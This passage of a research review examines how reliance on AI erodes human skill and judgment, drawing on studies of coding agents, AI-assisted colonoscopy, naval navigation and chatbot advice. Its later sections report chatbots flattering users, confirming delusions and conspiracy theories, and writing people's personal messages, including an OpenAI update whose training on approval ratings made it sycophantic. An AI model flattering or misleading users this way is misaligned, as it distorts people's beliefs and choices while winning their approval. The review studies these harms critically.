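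Instead of asking volunteers to give up AI, researchers can also study people who have not yet adopted it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a proposed change. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A programmer could easily feel much faster while her firm gained less. This method avoids the problem of volunteers refusing to work without AI, but it works only while some firms have not yet adopted it.

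A third approach is to compare an organisation with its own past. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. The comparison also does not show how quickly Anthropic's staff could work today without AI.

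The most direct remedy is to keep measuring how people work without AI while they still can. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and Paskov and colleagues propose shared libraries of standard tasks and agreed rules for comparison groups. A firm could have a few programmers complete the same kinds of task without AI every six months, starting before their skills decline.

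### Supervising AI or ceasing to check it

Programmers who keep using AI also delegate more to it over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

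This could be the drift that the claim about dependence predicts, in which people get used to one level of delegation and then accept the next. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic's explanation is that people learn a different way of supervising. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and interrupt the agent when she sees it. She may well supervise better this way, since approving dozens of harmless actions one at a time takes attention away from the risky ones.

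The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more input from anyone. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them. Those who reached 750 sessions within a few months were unusually heavy users, who may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its product more freedom.

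The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether people are catching mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. Researchers could distinguish learned supervision from drift by planting errors in an agent's work and following the same users over time. Users who catch more of the serious errors as they gain experience have learned to supervise, while the standards or attention of those who catch fewer but feel just as confident have slipped.

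In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for slipping standards in the records of 669 programmers before and after they began working with agents. Their coding effort held steady and their testing improved somewhat. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 programmers on projects where no agents were active. Awan therefore concluded that the cause was a wider change in software development.

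Awan's result is good evidence that working with agents doesn't make individual programmers careless. It is weaker evidence against a general shift in what programmers accept, because looser review standards could spread from projects that use agents to those that don't, and programmers in the comparison group may have used AI in ways the project's records don't show.

A more recent Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used an AI model to classify who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the task delegated more per instruction. A typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. This supports the view that heavy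 delegation can go with good supervision. However, the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, and precise directions would themselves help an agent do more.

### Learning to program with AI

Expertise matters most when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verifiable success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of today's experts learned their trade before agents existed. Respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average and using agents for seven months. People who start now may not acquire the same knowledge.

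Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in an experiment published by Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete coding tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group that worked by hand scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

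Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or who had the assistant write code and then asked questions until they understood it, tended to score 65% or more. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious. The experiment also covered only one short session with a chat assistant, so it does not show how much people learn over months of work, or when they use agents that do most of the coding.

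The programmers in this experiment failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had. A newcomer who has always used AI may assume her level of understanding is normal for the job. Generational amnesia could begin this way in programming, even while her older colleagues remember exactly what they used to do by hand.

A programmer who works with AI may not need everything that earlier programmers knew. In Anthropic's study, people in software occupations verifiably succeeded in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows which rules a program must enforce can direct an agent well without being able to write the program herself. If knowledge of the problem matters most, programmers could give up much of their fluency in writing code and reasonably endorse the change.

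Debugging is harder to give up, because programmers need it when the agent fails. A firm could let newcomers delegate routine coding but have them find and fix some faults without AI, and test them on this each year. The tests would show the firm whether newcomers could take over from the agent, and would give newcomers a record of their unaided skill before they decided they no longer wanted it.

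## Endoscopists and naval navigators: unaided skill lost and restored

Few firms know how well their programmers work without AI. Clinics that perform colonoscopies can measure this more easily for their doctors, because many already record what the doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers, so the rate is a standard measure of an endoscopist's skill.

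### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using an AI system that draws a green box on the doctor's screen around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall, sometimes an adenoma). The centres were in a trial, so the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the days without AI with those from the three months before the system arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

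| Period | AI system | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet in use | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues could see the decline only because the clinics had reports from before the AI arrived, and because doctors in the trial still did some colonoscopies without AI afterwards. A clinic that started counting in 2022 would have seen detection rates of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, and concluded that AI helped its doctors find more. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had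 also been using it. A coding tool would likewise look better as programmers fell out of practice.

The figure for colonoscopies with AI is also a reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months before. If loss of skill were the only change, using AI should have made up for much of it, since earlier trials found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors may have been looking less carefully even with the AI on, or the patients examined in 2022 may have had fewer adenomas.

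The patients could well have been different. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients in the main comparison, which makes it hard to adjust for a change in the mix of patients. Doctors doing so many more examinations may also have been more tired or hurried.

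The doctors may have been missing mostly the less dangerous growths. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these were too rare for the comparison to rule out a substantial change.

### Later studies disagree

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling (losing a skill through reliance on a tool) only in the Polish study. The review lists the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends as other possible explanations for the fall.

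The most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after the researchers had taken it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but a small loss remains possible.

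Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's green box may search less actively on a day without it, then search properly again once the AI is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. It would still matter in an outage, because doctors would have no warning and no weeks to readjust. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

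A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at one hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived even improved.

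A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working with AI found fewer large adenomas, and that the group examined without AI had more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, and the study was not randomised, so some of the difference may come from which patients were examined with AI. If the letter is right, AI makes doctors worse at the most important part of the examination while they use it, and a rising adenoma detection rate would hide this.

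Experienced endoscopists may be losing skill by working with AI, but the evidence so far has not established this. The most useful next study would be a trial that randomly assigned doctors, and not only days, to work with or without AI.

### Whether doctors noticed, and whether they minded

The Polish research team, led by Marcin Romańczyk, had not expected the fall and so had collected no data on why it happened, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*.

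It would have been remarkable if the doctors had noticed it in their own work. In the three months after AI arrived, each performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without it. At the earlier rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the later rate in about eight. A difference of two patients in three months could easily be chance, and an adenoma that a doctor misses gives no sign that it was there. To detect a fall of this size reliably (an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% level of significance), the number of colonoscopies needed in each period is roughly

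n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. With rates of 28.4% and 22.4%, n is about 820. A single doctor doing 34 unaided colonoscopies every three months would need six years to do that many, so only pooled records could have shown the fall.

Doctors also overlook improvements. Researchers compared 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, some of which had received AI devices. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the devices and fell by 0.7 points where they did not. Of the surveyed doctors who had the devices, 40% perceived no effect on their detection rate.

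Doctors are well aware of the risk in general terms, however. In a 2026 survey cited in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues surveyed 476 endoscopists around the world in early 2023 for *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (2026). Some 37% expected AI to make endoscopists dependent or less skilled, and 26% disagreed. But 90% thought AI would improve the quality of endoscopy, and 84% said they would probably use a polyp detector if they had one.

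So a doctor may expect her colleagues to lose skill, fail to see the loss in herself, and welcome the tool anyway. That could be reasonable, because the patient benefits if the AI finds more than the doctor's loss of skill makes her miss. But she cannot judge the tradeoff well without knowing her own unaided detection rate.

### Skills that doctors never acquire

The Polish doctors had decades of unaided practice. If they lost some of their skill, they could probably recover it faster than they first learned it. A doctor who has always trained with AI may have no unaided skill to recover.

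Over several cohorts, skills that people never acquire can matter more than skills they lose. Imagine a department of 20 endoscopists who find adenomas in 28% of patients when they work unaided. Each year one retires, and the department hires a replacement who trained with AI and would find adenomas in only 22% without it. The department's unaided rate falls to 25% after ten years and 22% after 20. Nobody's skill has declined, so a study that retested each doctor over the years would find no deskilling. By the end, none of the original doctors is left to show newcomers how well a doctor can do unaided, which is how generational amnesia would take hold.

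It is not yet clear whether AI holds trainees back. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. On average, these doctors had been in the study about 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, but their unaided detection had not clearly improved. AI may have kept them from learning, or they may already have learned most of what practice could teach them. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no group who trained for the same time without ever using AI.

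Much of the research on trainees measures how much AI adds to their performance, not what they can do alone after years of learning with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, compares their detection with and without AI. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that AI could both cause a lack of skill in trainees and hide it until they have to work without the AI. Anthropic found something similar on a small scale in an experiment with programmers, where those who had used AI did worse on a quiz about what they had just worked on.

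Trainees seem to expect this. In *Training future endoscopists*, Herman, Dominitz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 88 American doctors training in gastroenterology, most of whom could already use AI in at least one of their hospitals. 58% thought they would miss polyps if they trained with AI and later lost it. 62.5% said that after training with AI they would prefer a job that offered it, and 82% wanted every training programme to provide it. Only six wanted to keep it out of training altogether.

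These trainees do not deny the loss, so they do not fit the description of preference inversion. Some may have meant only that AI catches polyps any doctor would miss, not that doctors would lose skill. The trainees who volunteered may also have been keener on AI than most. But if their answers are representative, many new doctors will choose hospitals partly for the AI, and a hospital that chose to do without it would find it harder to recruit.

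Respondents most often favored introducing AI in the second year of training, which Herman and colleagues think may reflect a belief that doctors should learn the foundations first.

### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

In celestial navigation, sailors find a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon with a sextant. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) reports that the US Naval Academy, which trains officers, stopped teaching the subject as a course in 1998. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy ended all celestial navigation training in 2006.

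The Navy resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for midshipmen, the Academy's students, in 2015. It planned to extend the training to enlisted sailors in autumn 2016. The stated reason was fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation or a ship's computers. "The problem is, there's no backup," said Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Academy's navigation department.

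The danger was not new. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* describes a surprise military exercise in 1997 that exposed serious weaknesses in the armed forces' computer systems. The Academy dropped its course the following year. Military Times (2015) reports that the decision caused a stir among older navigators, so people who knew what the Navy was losing did object. By 2015, the Navy's leadership had come to share their concern. The Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, directed that the subject return, and the Navy added it to the list of skills that every new officer must have.

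The restored training was much smaller than the training that had been dropped. The Academy's new programme lasted three hours. Midshipmen also studied celestial navigation on summer training cruises, and the U.S. Navy expected nearly 600 of them to gain a practical understanding of its benefits and of a day's work in navigation. This is far from evidence that they could navigate across an ocean. The smaller Coast Guard Academy, which dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008, later required it for both first-year and final-year students, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

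The Navy gave up very little to restore a lost skill, and it still depends on satellites. The case is therefore better evidence that an institution can recover a backup skill than that it would sacrifice a lot to become independent again.

### Manual flying

Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots. In 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed, killing all 228 people on board, after ice crystals disrupted its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Rogelberg writes that the crew had not been effectively trained to fly by hand in those conditions and followed faulty guidance from another automated system.

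In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable. It has since made manual flying part of pilots' compulsory simulator training, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Accident figures are a poor guide to how much this has helped, because fatal airline crashes are rare and aircraft and training have changed in many other ways since 2013. Testing pilots in a simulator before and after a period of regular manual flying would be a better guide.

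A pilot can fail in a simulator without hurting anyone. An endoscopist could take a similarly safe test using recorded colonoscopies in which other doctors have identified every visible adenoma. This would test whether she can spot a growth on a screen, but not whether she steers the camera well enough to bring it into view.

### Could medicine do the same?

The Navy could restore celestial navigation because it knew what it had once taught, feared an outage, could still find teachers, and had someone with the authority to order the training. Medicine meets these conditions to different degrees.

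Endoscopy has a better record of skill than the Navy had, because the adenoma detection rate measures what doctors achieve and not just what they were taught. But it shows their unaided skill only if clinics separate colonoscopies with AI from those without. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's recommendation to monitor detection before, during and after the introduction of AI. They add that clinics might need a period without AI to see its effect on their doctors, and might consider withdrawing it if the results are bad. A clinic that always has the AI on and tracks only its overall rate could follow the recommendation for years without learning what its doctors can do alone. Many other medical skills have no comparable measure, so a similar loss in, say,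 taking a patient's history could go unrecorded.

Fear of an outage is a much weaker reason to maintain unaided skill in medicine. A ship without a position may run aground that night, and an aircraft without a competent pilot may crash within minutes. If a polyp detector fails, the doctor carries on and perhaps misses an adenoma, which may or may not become cancer years later. Nobody will be able to trace that cancer to a morning when the AI was down. Fear of losing their skills may have to motivate doctors as fear of a cyberattack motivated the Navy.

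For now, many people can still teach the unaided skills. The Academy resumed celestial training only nine years after all such training had ended, so many officers who had learned the subject were still serving. ExecutiveGov reports that Captain Timothy Tisch, an instructor from outside the Academy, also offered it his teaching materials. Most endoscopists working today learned without AI, but the Polish doctors average 27.6 years' experience, and many of them will retire within the next 10 or 15 years. A hospital that decides in 2045 to revive unaided colonoscopy may have to rely on teachers who have never practised without AI.

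Authority is the hardest to find. Mori and colleagues agreed that endoscopists should be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, but thought there was too little evidence to say when trainees should start using it, and their recommendations are not binding. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A hospital or a national screening programme could still order regular days without AI. This is technically simple, since the system in the Polish trial turned itself off on the chosen dates.

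Doctors would find fewer adenomas on such days. In the American veterans' hospitals, AI raised detection by about 4.9 percentage points relative to hospitals without it. If a clinic there worked unaided one day in 20, it would find adenomas in two or three fewer patients for every 1,000 it examined. It could reduce that number by reserving those days for patients at low risk. In return, its doctors would get regular practice and the clinic would learn their unaided detection rate. It is unknown whether one day in 20 is enough to maintain the skill.

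The Polish centres could justify days without AI because colonoscopy with and without it were both routine care. That justification will weaken as AI becomes standard. Once patients and courts expect AI, a day without it will look like substandard treatment, and a hospital that wants to start unaided practice will have to defend it to each patient examined without AI.

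## Chatbot users who approve of handing over their judgment

When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and then does what it recommends, researchers can look at how she rates the conversation and whether she expresses regret. They can't measure her judgment without AI the way a clinic can measure how many adenomas a doctor finds without it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a chatbot leads people to believe false things, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this situational disempowerment. They do not count losing a skill by itself, such as when someone gives up navigating by the stars because she has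 GPS.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes her beliefs about her health. The doctor could disempower her, but does so only by acting against what she considers her interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

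A small AI model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these ratings and from AI-written summaries of similar conversations.

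In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates are therefore approximate.

| What the chatbot may distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him | 0.048% |
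| Value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot to tell right from wrong | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. The measured rates of actual disempowerment are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

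People usually asked for the judgments they received. Some wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave a verdict without asking what they considered acceptable. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, then came back for the next one. Users rarely pushed back. The potential for distorted beliefs tended to grow during the conversation, as users built on each confirmation, while the potential for distorted value judgments and actions mostly stayed level.

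To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

The rise in potential could be due to people getting used to handing over more of their judgment. But the researchers did not follow individuals, so the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude improved, fewer users would have had a failed coding task to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. A shift between topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the potential also rose within the topics where it was already highest. Users may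 also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or newer versions of Claude may have behaved differently.

### Why some people regret it and others do not

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true of all three kinds of potential and across all topics. Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's judgment against their own values or had adopted its value judgments, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Cases of adopted value judgments appeared in the rated conversations but not in the December sample.

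The AI-written summaries suggest why. People who had sent a former partner or a relative messages that Claude drafted often regretted it at once. They felt the words were not theirs and that they should have trusted their intuition. People who had adopted a conspiracy theory mostly went on believing it, even after they had lost money or relationships because of it.

Users' approval is least reliable where a chatbot has misled them most successfully, because they don't notice the harm. Someone who regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote has noticed it, so she has a reason to write the next one herself. But a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him sees nothing to correct, and he may be grateful that it seemed to take him seriously when nobody else did.

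This man may not have an adaptive preference. He may want the truth as much as ever and think he has found it. If so, he is more like the young fishers who did not know what had once lived in the sea. Better information could help him, but he now has a reason to distrust anyone who offers it.

Approval ratings for distorted actions are low partly because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases largely by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation seldom give it a thumbs up. Their method would miss a woman who sent a message the chatbot wrote for her, liked the result and never noticed that the message misrepresented her. The low ratings therefore do not show that people usually regret letting a chatbot decide.

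### What a thumbs up can show

Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating in this study covered a whole conversation, so it could reflect Claude's tone or a useful fact as much as its judgment of a marriage. Users also had no alternative reply to compare. Someone who asked for a script and got one may have been satisfied because Claude did what she asked, but might have been even happier with a reply that helped her find her own words.

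Most ratings also come too early. A person can rate advice about a quarrel before she knows whether it ended the quarrel. To find out whether people endorse handing over such decisions, researchers would have to ask them again weeks later, when they knew how things turned out, and show them what they might have decided without help.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) distinguish between serving what a person wants now and what she wants for herself overall. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette now, but smoking it doesn't serve what she wants overall. A thumbs up records only whether a response satisfied what the user wanted at the time. Even so, some of the approval may be well founded. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may have a robust desire to defer, and someone exhausted by a long dispute may be glad, on reflection, that a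 chatbot wrote the letter.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a separate AI system that learns from people's choices or ratings to predict which replies they will like. The chatbot then learns to give replies the preference model scores highly. If people prefer confident verdicts over questions about what they want, the chatbot will learn to give more verdicts.

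So far this only caters to a preference people already have. Their preferences would start to adapt if getting verdicts every day changed what they expected from a chatbot and they then rated its replies by the new standard. Developers would then be training the chatbot on preferences it had helped to form.

An invented example shows why the ratings might not reveal this. Suppose a score of 0 means that a chatbot leaves every decision to the user and 100 means that it makes them all. The chatbot starts at 60, but users would prefer 40. In each round of training, the developers move the chatbot a fraction k of the way towards what users want. Meanwhile, users get used to the chatbot, and what they want moves a fraction m of the way towards what they have. The two scores meet at

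(60m + 40k) / (m + k)

If users' preferences do not move, m is 0 and the chatbot ends up at 40, as they wished. If the preferences and the chatbot move equally fast, they meet at 50. Users are then fully satisfied, and their latest ratings don't show that they once wanted 40. But the process stops at 50. The chatbot would take over more and more only if users kept wanting slightly more than they had.

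There is good evidence that training on approval can change a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and this probably contributed to the change. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

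OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, so people inside or outside the company can notice when approval has made a chatbot worse. But the change was sudden and obvious. If it had taken two years, each version would have seemed much like the one before.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, describes similar problems at another developer. People tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. Skipping it after questions matters here because a chatbot meant to help people make up their own minds has to ask them questions. The developers decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

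Sharma and colleagues found weaker evidence of the problem when they tested one of Anthropic's preference models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a person's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have selected them more often when it had more replies to choose from, but the rate changed little. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset people's preference for verdicts, but it did not reliably select against disempowering replies either.

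### Whether people's preferences change too

Chatbots may also change what their users want, but this is less certain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. A random half, who were given a sycophantic chatbot, ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends than the others, yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In related experiments with imagined quarrels, telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to these effects on their judgment.

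Cheng and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop, because developers have little reason to remove a fault that users like. The experiment shows that a single flattering conversation can change how people judge a quarrel. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment does not show that flattery makes people want more of it over time.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They altered the internal workings of an AI model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale.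 By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

The people with a cold chatbot came to like what they had, much as the invented example predicts. Those with a warm one came to like theirs less, so using a chatbot does not automatically make people approve of it more. A developer who relied on first impressions would also build a warmer chatbot than people would want after a month.

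People became more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. They felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the four weeks, although they felt less and less understood. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which also happens in some addictions. The comparison with addiction has limits, because the researchers set how often people talked, and much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

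After the failed update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' results support this in cases where a chatbot's appeal wears off. But adaptation would be hardest to see in long-term satisfaction, since by then people may have forgotten what they first wanted. Developers could keep early ratings for comparison and also measure results that do not depend on approval, such as whether people made up after a quarrel.

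### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ordinary use in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Some organisations could still use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

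OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand if it includes people with free accounts, who could not choose the model. It could also still mean a lot of people, since ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. Even so, most users had clearly switched to other models. Some may have preferred the newer ones, and others may have just used the default.

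*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first protest, in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. A third user had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

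Many people also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely than the rest to appeal to rights or fair treatment (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Words about losing a choice and words about a right to choose naturally occur together, so the link is weaker evidence than it looks. But people can resent a company for taking something away without notice even if they could easily manage without it.

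*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Posts could give two reasons. The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, followed closely by the demand to keep or restore the model.

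Neither study shows what GPT-4o's users in general thought. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. An AI model sorted Wu's posts into categories, and its reliability has been only partly checked. People may also exaggerate their grief in public to win back a product.

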